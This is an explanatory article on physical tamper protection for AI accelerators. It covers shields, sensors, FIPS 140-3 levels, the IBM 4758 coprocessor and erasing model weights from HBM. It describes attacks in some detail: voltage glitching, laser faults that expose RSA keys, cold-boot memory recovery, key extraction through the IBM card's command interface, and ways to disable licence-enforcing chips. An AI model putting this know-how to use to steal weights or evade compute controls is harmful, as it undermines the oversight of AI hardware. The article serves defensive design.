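# Physical tamper protection for AI chips: shields, sensors and memory erasure

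## What an attacker with the chip in hand can do, and what tamper protection means

Physical tamper protection defends a device against people who can touch it. It combines barriers that make a chip or circuit board hard to open, sensors that detect attempts to open it, and circuits that erase secrets or disable the device once a sensor trips. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* traces the idea to naval codebooks, which were weighted so that a crew facing capture could sink them. Designers later built cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case, and then the sealed processors that banks use to check PINs.

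AI chips, or accelerators, are a recent addition to the list. They are processors, such as data-centre GPUs, built to run or train AI models. While a model runs, the accelerator holds its weights (the numbers the model has learned), and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Some researchers also want accelerators to enforce rules, for instance by working only under a valid licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that this reverses the usual situation, in which chip security protects the user's secrets from other people. A chip that enforces a rule must resist its own user, who may have bought it legally and can work on it in private.

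### From the server to the die

A data-centre server is a metal chassis containing host processors, ordinary memory, storage, network cards and, usually, several accelerators. The model's weights move from storage into the host's memory and then to the accelerators. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that an intruder with full control of the host's operating system may be able to take the weights at this stage without attacking the accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for guarding highly valuable models, therefore calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator.

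Each accelerator sits on a circuit board with the voltage regulators that feed it and, typically, a small flash chip that stores its firmware. On a chip with secure boot, the hardware checks the firmware's digital signature before starting, so if an attacker rewrites the flash chip, the accelerator should not start. The regulators are more vulnerable, because an attacker who controls the supply voltage can disturb the computation.

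The package is the flat component in the middle of the board. It contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Both rest on a silicon interposer, a thin slab full of fine wiring that connects them. The HBM holds the weights in use, and small buffers on the die hold the portion that the circuits are currently working on. Permanent keys usually sit on the die itself, in fuses or a similar one-time memory, close to the circuits that check firmware. The die normally lies face down, with its transistors and wiring towards the interposer. Its bare backside faces the lid or the cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, so removing the cooling exposes the back of the silicon.

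Whether the HBM belongs to the protected interior is a matter of judgement. Ordinary memory modules expose a bus (a set of shared signal lines) that an attacker can listen to. Moving the memory into the package takes those lines off the board, and Lee and colleagues report that some security designs for GPUs trust HBM as much as the die. That is reasonable if the attacker leaves the package closed, but an attacker who opens it might separate the parts and reassemble them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore count the joints between compute dies, memory and interposer among the weak points.

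### What the attacker wants

An attacker's most familiar aim is to steal secrets, such as model weights and keys. Someone who copies a signing key can forge attestation, the signed statement by which hardware reports what it is and what software it runs. Erasure is a good defense against theft because an attacker whose probe arrives after the key is erased gets the chip but not the key. This defense fails if data remains in memory after power-off or attempted erasure, a problem called data remanence.

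An attacker may instead want to change what the model computes. Lee and colleagues cite work in which small changes to a network's parameters dramatically altered its predictions. Erasing keys does little against this attack because the attacker reads nothing. A disturbance that changes a few stored bits can also leave every barrier intact, so the defence has to come from sensors that detect the disturbance or from checks on the stored values and results.

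Attackers are hardest to stop when they want to remove a restriction on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking circuits across a die. The main attacker it considers is a covert private project with roughly $1 billion and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips at scale. Its more ambitious case is a state that does so openly. Neither attacker needs to learn a secret, because both want the arithmetic circuits, which still work after the keys are erased. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that permits a set amount of computation. An attacker could defeat it by making the meter undercount or by cutting the circuit that slows the chip when the licence runs out.

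Erasure helps in this case only if the chip cannot run without what it erases. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, as one option, deleting the key that a GPU needs to boot. Because an attacker who can bypass the boot check would still have a working processor, the paper also lists permanent measures: blowing fuses, deleting calibration constants that the chip's external connections depend on, or physically destroying the die. After a false alarm, an operator can load new keys into an erased module but cannot repair a destroyed accelerator.

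### How far in the attacker goes

Some attacks don't require opening the package. The voltage glitch is a standard example of fault injection, which means disturbing a circuit so that it computes or stores a wrong value. Inside a chip, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates before the next tick of the clock, when a register stores whatever value has arrived. Gates slow down when the supply voltage drops, so a very short, well-timed drop can make one signal late and cause the register to store the wrong value. If that value was the result of a signature check, the chip may accept a forged signature. The attacker uses ordinary laboratory electronics, including a connection to the supply lines on the board, a fast switch and a precise timer. Attackers can also learn about the data a chip processes without disturbing it, by measuring its power consumption, which varies with that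 data. Accelerators blur this signal by doing many operations at once, and Lee and colleagues observe that attackers often see only totals.

In a second group of attacks, the attacker opens the package without touching the wiring. According to Anderson, a millilitre of fuming nitric acid is usually enough to dissolve the epoxy over a smart card's chip. On an accelerator, the attacker would remove the cold plate and any lid, and could then aim an infrared laser through the back of the chip, because silicon lets some infrared through. The light releases charge in a transistor and can flip a bit. The attacker mainly needs a microscope and a pulsed laser.

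Flipping a single bit can be enough to expose a private key. In the RSA signature scheme, the private key depends on two secret primes, p and q, of which only the product N = pq is public. To save time, many chips compute a signature separately modulo p and modulo q and then combine the halves. If a laser shot spoils the q half while the chip is signing a number m, the chip outputs a faulty signature s for which s^e = m holds modulo p but fails modulo q, where e is the public exponent. So s^e − m is a multiple of p but not of q, and its greatest common divisor with N is p. Anyone can compute that divisor quickly, then divide N by it to get q and recover the private key. *Tamper Resistance* therefore advises programmers to check the results of critical computations before releasing them.

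The most invasive attacks cut or probe the chip's wiring. Anderson shows a smart-card chip in which a laser has opened eight trenches through the thin glass layer above the data bus, so that fine needles can touch the lines. The needles are part of a probing station, a microscope with micromanipulators that chip makers use for testing and anyone can buy second-hand. If the design does not mask its computations, an attacker can reconstruct an encryption key from a recording of a single bus line. For smaller targets, attackers can use a focused ion beam, a machine that images, cuts and deposits material with a resolution below 10 nanometres and rents for about $100 an hour. According to Anderson, skilled reverse engineers are now scarcer than the machines.

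In 1991 IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, each with better instruments than the last. Anderson calls the scheme a bit dated, because outsiders now rent the equipment that once distinguished the funded organisations.

It is uncertain how far the experience with smart cards applies to accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve, and that unlocking one chip would take thousands of precise edits. O'Gara and colleagues agree that smaller features and more metal layers make a target harder to find, but add that microscopes and ion beams keep getting cheaper. Much also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone stealing weights has to succeed only once, on one chip, whereas someone unlocking chips by editing their wiring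 must repeat the work on every chip, which may be ruinously expensive even if the cost of a single attack is trivial to a thief.

Many defences do not cover this deepest class of attack. *BARE-AI* (2026), a design for detecting flipped bits in AI hardware, excludes microprobing from its threat model on the grounds that microprobing defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally.

### Resistance, evidence and response

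A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if tampering with it would cost more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can afford, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could afford it. A tamper-evident device does not stop the attack but leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply. A tamper-responsive device detects the attack and immediately erases its secrets (zeroisation) or disables itself.

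Tamper evidence deters attackers who fear discovery. A company that wants to cheat secretly may leave a sealed accelerator alone if inspectors will check the seal next month, but the seal won't deter a government that no longer cares what inspectors think. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for sealing accelerators, therefore recommends tamper-evident enclosures where someone can inspect the hardware and misuse doesn't need to be stopped immediately. They are poorly suited to protecting model weights, because finding a broken seal doesn't undo the theft. Seals also vary in quality, and the proposal mentions Cold War designs that attackers can apparently defeat.

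Tamper response has its own difficulties. Sensors and erasure circuits need power, even during shipping and storage, so designers add batteries or look for enclosures whose physical properties supply the key. Sensors also give false alarms. Anderson notes that a module which destroys its keys when frozen may not survive normal delivery, because aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C, and that he and his colleagues have bought modules on eBay that arrived dead. False alarms are a bigger problem for AI because its clusters are large. If each sealed accelerator gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have two or three a day.

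### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The best-known benchmark for tamper protection is FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in March 2019 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, which takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates the result. The table gives the physical requirements, as summarised by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and in the chip maker AMD's primer on the standard, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

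| Level | Barrier | Detection and response | Temperature, voltage and faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None | None |
| 2 | Covering that hides the interior | Evidence of tampering | None |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating; protection from direct probing | Sensors on removable covers and doors, with immediate zeroisation | Protection or testing |
| 4 | As level 3 | Sensors around the whole enclosure, with zeroisation | Protection, plus defences against fault injection |

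At level 3, sensors guard the places where a technician would open the box, so lifting the lid erases the keys. They don't have to detect drilling through a side wall, where the design relies on the wall's strength. At level 4, the sensing layer surrounds everything, so drilling should trip it too. Anderson calls the gap between the two levels huge and writes that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. He attributes the gap to the standard's history. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, but the first version of the standard, in 1994, kept the lowest three and turned the sixth into level 4. Many of the better commercial products then aimed for an unofficial level in between, which the trade called "level 3.5".

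An attacker can push a module outside its normal temperature or voltage range in the hope that it misbehaves. At Level 3, the maker can choose between environmental failure protection and environmental failure testing. Protection is circuitry that watches temperature and voltage and shuts the module down or erases its secrets when they leave the permitted range. Testing only requires a laboratory to show that the module stays secure under such conditions. Level 4 requires the protective circuitry, as well as protection against fault injection, which the standard calls fault induction (atsec, 2024).

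An open draft of the standard, NIST (2009), is more detailed than the 2019 document but differs from the final rules, since it did not address temperature and voltage until level 4. It still shows what the testers had in mind. Ventilation holes at level 3 had to keep out a single jointed probe, and zeroisation had to finish before an attacker could recover anything after detection. A single chip could reach level 4 without a sensing layer if it had a hard, opaque coating that would probably wreck the chip when someone pried it off or dissolved it.

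A certificate covers only what is inside the boundary the maker declares. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a hardware security module, a box that stores keys for other computers, with a sealed lid, tamper switches and baffles behind its vents, but the level 3 boundary surrounds only a smaller module inside the box. Similarly, an accelerator could contain a validated security processor while its computing circuits and HBM remained outside the boundary. A tamper response would then erase the processor's keys but would not be required to erase the weights. NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

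FIPS 140-3 does not certify accelerators as such. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance chips, and they report that existing tamper protections have had little testing on such hardware. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat without letting a probe in.

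## The IBM cryptographic coprocessor and the mesh that triggers key erasure

The IBM 4758 is an expansion card with a small sealed computer on it. It went on sale in August 1997, and banks used it to handle customers' PINs without exposing the keys to their staff. The first version had a 66 MHz processor, a few megabytes of memory and encryption circuits. The 4758 remains the best-documented tamper-responsive device, because its designers published their reasoning, a laboratory attacked it for certification, and academics then spent about five years trying to break it.

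Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain why IBM's card had to detect an intrusion and destroy its secrets on its own, instead of relying on tamper evidence. They feared that a well-funded attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacks the card probably can't spot signs of tampering, and may be the attacker.

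### From the circuit board outwards

A cutaway drawing by Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor*, shows the circuit board under an inner cover. The security mesh surrounds both, followed by potting (a resin that sets into a solid block) and then a metal shield.

The mesh is a flexible sheet full of fine conductors. A monitoring circuit checks them for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. IBM folded the sheet around the whole package and brought a thin, flat cable out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole.

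IBM's earlier designs were weaker. Its μABYSS prototype from the mid-1980s had loops of thin nichrome wire set in epoxy. An attacker could sandblast the epoxy away to expose the wires, then attach a shunt, a bypass that keeps current flowing after the original wire is cut. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Sergei Skorobogatov showed in 2018 that acid etching and masking could expose a live chip under wires of this kind in a commercial security token. The 4758's conductors are harder to bypass because they are non-metallic and run in four overlapping zigzags through a urethane sheet. The potting has similar chemistry, which makes a conductor hard to find and even harder to connect to.

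Working circuits emit radio signals that can reveal the data they process, and a grounded metal shield weakens those signals. A filter on the power supply does the same for fluctuations in the current. Smith and Weingart describe the shield as surrounding the finished package, whereas Anderson places it inside the mesh, where an attacker cannot cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. Weingart's drawing, which shows a cover inside and a shield outside, may reconcile the two accounts.

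### A drilling attempt, step by step

If a thief pulls the card out of a server, the card loses the server's power, but a battery keeps the monitoring circuit and the key memory running.

The thief drills through the shield and into the potting. The bit soon cuts a conductor in the mesh or presses two mesh layers together. Either kind of damage changes the electrical values, which trips the monitoring circuit.

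The keys are in static RAM, which holds data only while it has power. The tamper circuit switches the memory's power connection to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. At the same time, it electrically isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could keep the memory powered.

The coprocessor erases its keys by shorting the memory's power connection, without using software. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, judged software too slow and unreliable for the task. Overwriting the keys would also take energy, and Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, point out that this energy is hard to guarantee during an attack.

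The circuit then holds the processor in reset. By the time the drill reaches the board, the card's private identity key is gone. The card had generated that key internally at the factory, and IBM's certification authority had signed a certificate for the matching public key. Without the private key, the card can no longer prove that it is genuine and unopened.

Data in the card's flash memory survives a tamper response, because flash keeps its contents without power and the tamper circuit may not have enough energy to erase it. The card therefore encrypts sensitive data before storing it in flash and keeps the key in battery-backed memory. Erasing the key makes the data unreadable, which is called cryptographic erasure. This also keeps the memory that needs erasing very small, at 32K in the second version of the card (IBM, 2000).

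Dyer and colleagues concede that a damaged card might still run the same programs, although it could not authenticate itself or recover its stored data. This protection is good enough for a bank, which cares about the keys rather than the processor.

### Why a mesh is not enough

A careful attacker would try to disable the erasure before touching the mesh. The simplest way is to chill the card, because cold static RAM can keep its data even when its power connection is shorted to ground. Ionising radiation has a similar effect and can also disrupt the circuits. The card therefore erases its keys when it detects cold or radiation, while the memory can still be erased.

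Other sensors guard against fault injection by detecting abnormal voltages and temperatures. The designers couldn't treat every abnormal reading as an attack, because the voltage falls through the low range whenever someone switches the server off. Weingart's slides and Smith and Weingart describe how the designers used milder responses where they could.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Temperature below a preset limit | Erase keys |
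| Temperature above the operating limit | Hold processor in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase keys |
| Supply voltage below the operating range | Hold processor in reset |
| Supply voltage above the permitted maximum | Erase keys |
| Battery low | Warn the owner |
| Battery failed | Erase keys |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erase keys |

The card also generates its own clock signals, so an attacker cannot make the processor malfunction by adding or removing pulses on the clock line from the server.

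Even without tampering, a memory cell that holds the same value for years can acquire a lasting bias towards it. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4758's software prevents this bias by periodically inverting the stored bits.

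### What batteries and false alarms cost the owner

Without its battery, the card would be unprotected whenever the server was off. Weingart notes that his team had to fit all the detection and erasure circuitry into a "battery budget".

The batteries run down, and owners have to replace them without interrupting the power supply. In its brochure for the card, IBM warns owners to follow the documented procedure, which uses a temporary battery holder. Removing the batteries without this procedure erases the card and makes it inoperable.

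Shipping is risky because the card's tamper protection is already active. IBM installs the identity key as the last step of manufacture, and the card must then stay within its safe storage temperatures until it reaches the customer. If IBM installed the key after delivery instead, an attacker might modify the card in transit. Smith and Weingart describe this as choosing security over ease of distribution.

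If a false alarm, such as one caused by a cold night in a warehouse, triggers erasure in a 4758, the owner needs a new card. Owners of early security modules could reload their keys after a technician had opened the lid, but a 4758 that has erased its identity cannot be distinguished from a card that someone has opened and rebuilt. The designers included a way to revive erased cards, using a secret that survives erasure. However, an attacker could take a card apart, read that secret and build an impostor. A revived card would therefore have needed a new certificate warning others of its history, and the product's support team decided not to offer revival.

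A bank with a few cards can keep a spare. Dyer and colleagues give no figures for how often false alarms occurred or how long the batteries lasted.

### What the tests covered

The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. At that level the hardware had to withstand any physical attack that the testing laboratory tried. The rule that the card must detect every penetration seemed at first to cover arbitrarily small holes, and nobody can build or test for that. Smith and colleagues therefore negotiated a limit with the laboratory and NIST, based on the best penetration techniques of the time.

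Their paper does not give the limit, but it recommends that the next version of the standard include a maximum size for undetected holes, and that a new level between 3 and 4 allow holes 10 to 100 times larger. Without a published figure, a buyer knows that the card passed but not how fine a probe the testers assumed.

Level 4 also required a mathematical model of the card's internal software and a proof that the model met its security rules. The proof covered the software that controls what the card loads and how it is configured, including its behaviour when power fails or the tamper circuit trips. It did not cover the banking programs that customers would later load. The full documentation was nearly 1,000 pages long.

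Anderson and his students at Cambridge worked on the card from 2000 to 2005, after its certification, and he writes that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware". This is better evidence of the card's security than the certificate alone, because the group had broken such devices before and had good reason to publish a successful attack. Anderson also considered the later 4765 not hugely different, so the result is some evidence for its security too.

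The evidence is thin and comes mainly from one laboratory, one university group and IBM's own engineers, who reported in 1998 that they had not managed to break their design. NIST publishes a security policy for each certified module, but the maker can withhold parts it considers proprietary, so outsiders don't know exactly what they would have to defeat. An intelligence agency that found a way in would be unlikely to announce it. The evidence supports the claim that the card is very hard for a capable laboratory to open. It gives much less reason to think the card would withstand a state that could work for years and destroy many cards in the attempt. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that physical security would remain a race.

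### Taking the keys through the command interface

The successful attacks on the 4758 exploited its software rather than breaching its enclosure. Most owners ran IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which accepts commands from the server to create, use and export keys. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the server could send a series of permitted commands that made the card leak PINs or keys. Bond and Richard Clayton then carried out a practical attack, described in the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*.

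The attack exploited how CCA handled triple DES, an encryption method that uses two 56-bit keys, A and B. Triple DES encrypts a block of data with A, decrypts the result with B, and encrypts again with A. If A and B are the same, the first two steps cancel out and only one DES encryption remains. A computer can find a single 56-bit key by trying the possibilities, but it cannot search all combinations of two different keys.

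Bond and Clayton had the card create many keys with identical halves and encrypt the same known block under each. They then searched for the keys outside the card, using an inexpensive board with a programmable chip. Having many targets shortened the search because they could check each guess against all of them at once. A DES key has 2^56 possible values, but with 2^14 targets the first match is expected after about 2^42 guesses, some 16,000 times fewer.

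The next step depended on a flaw in how CCA stored keys. It kept them on the server, encrypted under the card's master key, but did not tie the two halves of a key together. An attacker who had found two of the weak keys could join the left half of one to the right half of the other. The card accepted the result as an ordinary triple-DES key with two different halves, but the attacker knew both. The attacker could then have the card export its other keys encrypted under this one, and decrypt them outside the card.

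No sensor tripped, because nobody had physically tampered with the module and every command was valid. The formal proof didn't help either, because it did not cover CCA. Anderson traces many of the flaws to compatibility with older equipment and notes that most competing modules were worse. IBM fixed some of the flaws, but payment networks kept requiring new commands, which could introduce new weaknesses. Some banks now put firewalls in front of their security modules.

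Other makers have had similar problems. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto module by testing the emulator that came with its development kit. Exploiting the error let them install their own firmware on a real module, which made it possible to extract all its secrets. A sealed accelerator would be exposed to the same kind of attack, because it must also accept commands and return results.

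### Which devices hold level 4 now

IBM kept the line at level 4 under the second version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Cryptsoft's copy of NIST's list shows a level 4 certificate for the 4765 in 2011. The 4767, 4768 and 4769 followed, and NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the 4770, the most recent model. IBM (2023) reported that the payment-card industry had approved the 4770, which IBM sells for its z16 mainframes, as a security module.

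Private Machines, a much smaller company than IBM, applied the idea to a larger box. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes its ENFORCER R1 as a level 4 enclosure that erases its keys as soon as someone tampers with it. In its HashiCorp entry, *Private Machines*, the company claims that a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, is the first cloud-ready server certified to level 4. A sealed server is closer to what an AI data centre would need than a sealed card.

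All of these certificates were issued under FIPS 140-2 and have reached the end of their life. The rival manufacturer Utimaco, in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, gives 21 September 2026 as the date when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical. The 4770's certificate expires the same day. US agencies should no longer rely on a historical certificate for new purchases, though the status doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw.

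It is unclear whether either company has a replacement under FIPS 140-3. NIST (2026) listed 225 products undergoing laboratory tests on 28 November. They included two IBM storage modules, but no IBM coprocessor and nothing from Private Machines. Products leave that list once the laboratory submits its report, so a missing device may have moved to a later stage. Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 had reached that stage by September 2025, when sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) showed it awaiting review.

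## Cold-memory experiments and the problem of erasing weights in time

The IBM 4758 has only 32K of static memory to erase. An accelerator with 192 GB of HBM has about six million times as much, in a different kind of memory. The erasure methods that can work depend on how long each kind of memory keeps its contents without power.

### Static memory in a freezer

A static RAM (SRAM) cell stores a bit in a pair of small circuits that hold each other in their current state. When the power fails, some charge stays on the wires inside the cell, and if power returns before the charge has leaked away, the cell settles back into its old state. Charge leaks more slowly in the cold, so an attacker who chills the chip has more time to restore power.

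Engineers in the 1980s found that SRAM began to keep its data for longer after losing power at about −20 °C, and some makers designed their devices to erase themselves below that temperature. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested whether this threshold still held. He bought eight types of SRAM chip, made between 1987 and 2000, from an ordinary distributor. He filled each chip with all zeros or all ones, removed the power for a set time, restored it and counted the bits that had survived. He repeated the test at temperatures down to about −50 °C, using thermoelectric coolers and a domestic freezer, both with the supply pin disconnected and with it shorted to ground.

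Even without cooling, retention times varied widely between chips. A Toshiba chip from 1989 kept its data for 13.1 seconds with the pin disconnected and 3.5 seconds with it grounded. For an NEC chip from 1987, the times were 37 milliseconds disconnected and 12 milliseconds grounded. Grounding the pin, as the 4758 does, shortened retention by a factor of two to five. Chips that drew less standby current generally kept their data longer, probably because they leaked less.

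The −20 °C rule did not hold. Several chips kept data for a dangerously long time above that temperature, while others had to be at −50 °C or colder to keep 80% of their data for a minute. Skorobogatov writes that some chips retain data for a minute at room temperature, which seems to conflict with the 13.1-second maximum in his own table.

He used 80% as the threshold because an attacker can repair a slightly damaged key. If 13 bits of a 128-bit key are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 128!/(115! × 13!), or about 2^58, ways to choose them, and 10,000 computers that each test a billion keys a second would try them all in six hours. With 25 wrong bits there are about 2^88 possibilities, which would take the same computers roughly 800,000 years. An erasure circuit therefore has to keep the power off until at least a fifth of the bits have changed.

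Results from eight chip types made in 2000 or earlier are weak evidence about the SRAM in a current accelerator. More recently, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues found almost perfect retention for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C (*Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*). Retention can also change without warning, since chip makers don't normally control it. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a product can pass a remanence test with one make of SRAM and fail with the same make bought a year later. Skorobogatov recommends testing samples before use, then measuring the standby current of each chip in a batch as a quick check for outliers.

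### Dynamic memory and canned air

Computers keep most of their working data in dynamic RAM (DRAM), and HBM is a stacked form of DRAM. Each DRAM cell is a capacitor that stores a bit as the presence or absence of charge. The charge leaks, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. That interval is short enough for the cells that lose their charge fastest, and *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) notes that most cells keep their data for much longer.

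*Lest We Remember* (2008), by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, showed how an attacker could exploit the time memory takes to lose its contents after power is cut. They filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a pseudorandom pattern, let it decay and counted the errors. Completely decayed memory gives an error rate of about 50%, since half the bits match by chance. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, complete decay took from about 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine.

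They then cooled the chips of four machines to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster, and cut the power.

| Memory and year of computer | Time without power | Errors at operating temperature | Errors at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 300 s | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 600 s | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 360 s | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 80 s | 50% | 0.18% |

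In a more extreme test, the group moved a chilled module into liquid nitrogen for an hour. Only 0.17% of its bits had changed when they put it back.

For the attack, the group cut a computer's power, restored it and started a tiny program that copied the memory. If a computer wiped its memory at startup, an attacker could move the memory modules to one that didn't. The copies contained keys for several disk-encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. The group's automated attack unlocked a BitLocker-encrypted disk in about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

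Decay gave the keys little protection. Encryption software usually stores a key together with many values calculated from it, and Halderman and colleagues used these values to correct errors. With 10% of the bits decayed, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, within seconds. Skorobogatov's six-hour search, with about the same share of bits wrong, assumed that the attacker had only the damaged key, without the values calculated from it.

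Weights lack this redundancy, but an attacker may not need to recover every bit. Data-centre accelerators store error-correcting codes alongside their data, and Halderman and colleagues note that such codes could help an attacker repair some of the decayed bits.

### How far the results apply to HBM

It is hard to find published measurements of how long HBM or DDR5, the current type of server memory, keeps its data without power. Both lose data through the same physical process as memory did in 2008, but HBM runs hotter, and an attacker can't unplug it like a DDR5 module.

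Heat helps the defender because DRAM retention time falls exponentially as temperature rises. According to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), a retention time of 3 seconds at 45 °C corresponds to 246 milliseconds at 85 °C. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports tests in which working HBM2 chips ran at 48 to 86 °C. If HBM behaves similarly to other DRAM, a hot accelerator that suddenly loses power will lose its weights sooner than the computers of 2008 would have. An attacker could avoid this by chilling the package before cutting the power, perhaps with the accelerator's own liquid cooling.

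A thief also can't move HBM to another computer by pulling out a module, because the stacks are bonded into the package. The thief could instead try to restart the accelerator and read the memory through it. NVIDIA built a defence against this into its H100. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) reports that when a reset switches the chip's confidential mode on or off, it also locks the memory until the firmware has scrubbed it. The thief could also try to detach a cold stack and connect it to different electronics, where the lock has no effect, but that would take far more skill than the attacks of 2008.

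### Imprints from long storage

Cold-boot attacks work even on data that has been in memory for only a moment. Long storage leaves a different kind of trace, the lasting bias that the 4758 prevents by periodically inverting its stored bits. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) attributes such imprints to physical changes in the semiconductor, for instance those caused by hot carriers, electrons energetic enough to alter a transistor's behaviour. It advises against keeping a key in one location for more than several minutes.

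Inverting the bits can also help a cold-boot attacker. Loop-AES, one of the disk-encryption programs that Halderman and colleagues broke, kept a normal and an inverted copy of each key. Few other programs do this, so the pairs were easy to recognise, and each copy helped to correct errors in the other.

An accelerator that serves one model for months may hold the same weights in the same HBM cells throughout. No one knows whether this leaves a readable imprint. Gutmann's warning is some reason to vary where the weights are stored, but the danger to long-lived keys in SRAM is better documented.

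### Four ways to erase

| Method | Time | Energy needed after power fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Milliseconds to seconds when warm; minutes or hours when cold | Almost none | The attacker chills the memory or keeps it powered |
| Overwrite the data | At least 24 ms for 192 GB at 8 TB/s | 24 J at 1 kW | The accelerator stops before it finishes |
| Destroy the key | Nanoseconds, if the key is in a register | Negligible | The data is not encrypted, or a copy of the key survives |
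| Destroy the cells | Depends on the method | Enough to trigger a chemical charge | Some cells survive, or a false alarm destroys the hardware |

Cutting the power is the simplest way to erase the weights, but the attacker can prepare for it. Grounding the supply helps less with DRAM than with SRAM, because a switched-off transistor isolates each DRAM capacitor from the supply.

Large chips have a further weakness, because their parts often have separate power supplies. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that steals secrets from on-chip memory by keeping the memory's supply on while the rest of the chip shuts down. The data survives without any cooling. A tamper circuit therefore has to cut every supply that feeds the memory, and an attacker must not be able to reconnect it from outside.

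Destroying the memory cells avoids the problem of remanence. Anderson describes military devices whose memory chips sit in steel cans with a thermite charge, sized to destroy the chip without letting gas escape. The charge supplies its own energy, so the device needs power only to ignite it. Shipping thousands of accelerators with such charges would be difficult. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also proposes permanently disabling an accelerator, mainly to stop its owner from escaping a restriction.

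### Overwriting 192 GB

Suppose an accelerator has 192 GB of HBM and can write to it at 8 TB/s. Overwriting everything once takes

192 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (8 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 0.024 seconds.

If the accelerator draws 1 kW while it does this, it needs 1,000 W × 0.024 s = 24 J.

These figures are close to those of a recent product. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives 192 GB for each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 systems. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s for the next generation, Rubin, and says this is 2.8 times faster, which implies about 7.9 TB/s for Blackwell. NVIDIA lists 12 PB of HBM and 800 PB/s of bandwidth across 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 300 GB and 20 TB/s each. At that rate, overwriting a GPU's memory would take 15 milliseconds. Bandwidth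 has grown faster than capacity, so the minimum overwrite time has fallen.

The time and energy needed for erasure both look manageable. A drill advancing at 1 millimetre a second would move only 0.024 millimetres during the erasure. An AA battery stores several hundred times the energy required but could not deliver 1 kW, whereas capacitors could. The energy in a capacitor is ½CV², so to supply 24 J, a bank that starts at 48 V and can fall to 40 V before the accelerator stops working needs a capacitance of 2 × 24 ÷ (48² − 40²), or about 0.07 farads. A bank that size would be practical in a server but large for a crowded accelerator board.

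The harder problem is keeping the accelerator running for those 24 milliseconds. Its clocks, memory controllers and part of its firmware have to work, and the reserve power has to reach them. If an attacker cuts the connection between the capacitors and the package after 12 milliseconds, about half the weights remain in memory that may already be cold. The 24-millisecond figure also assumes peak bandwidth throughout and excludes the time needed to detect the attack and stop the running program.

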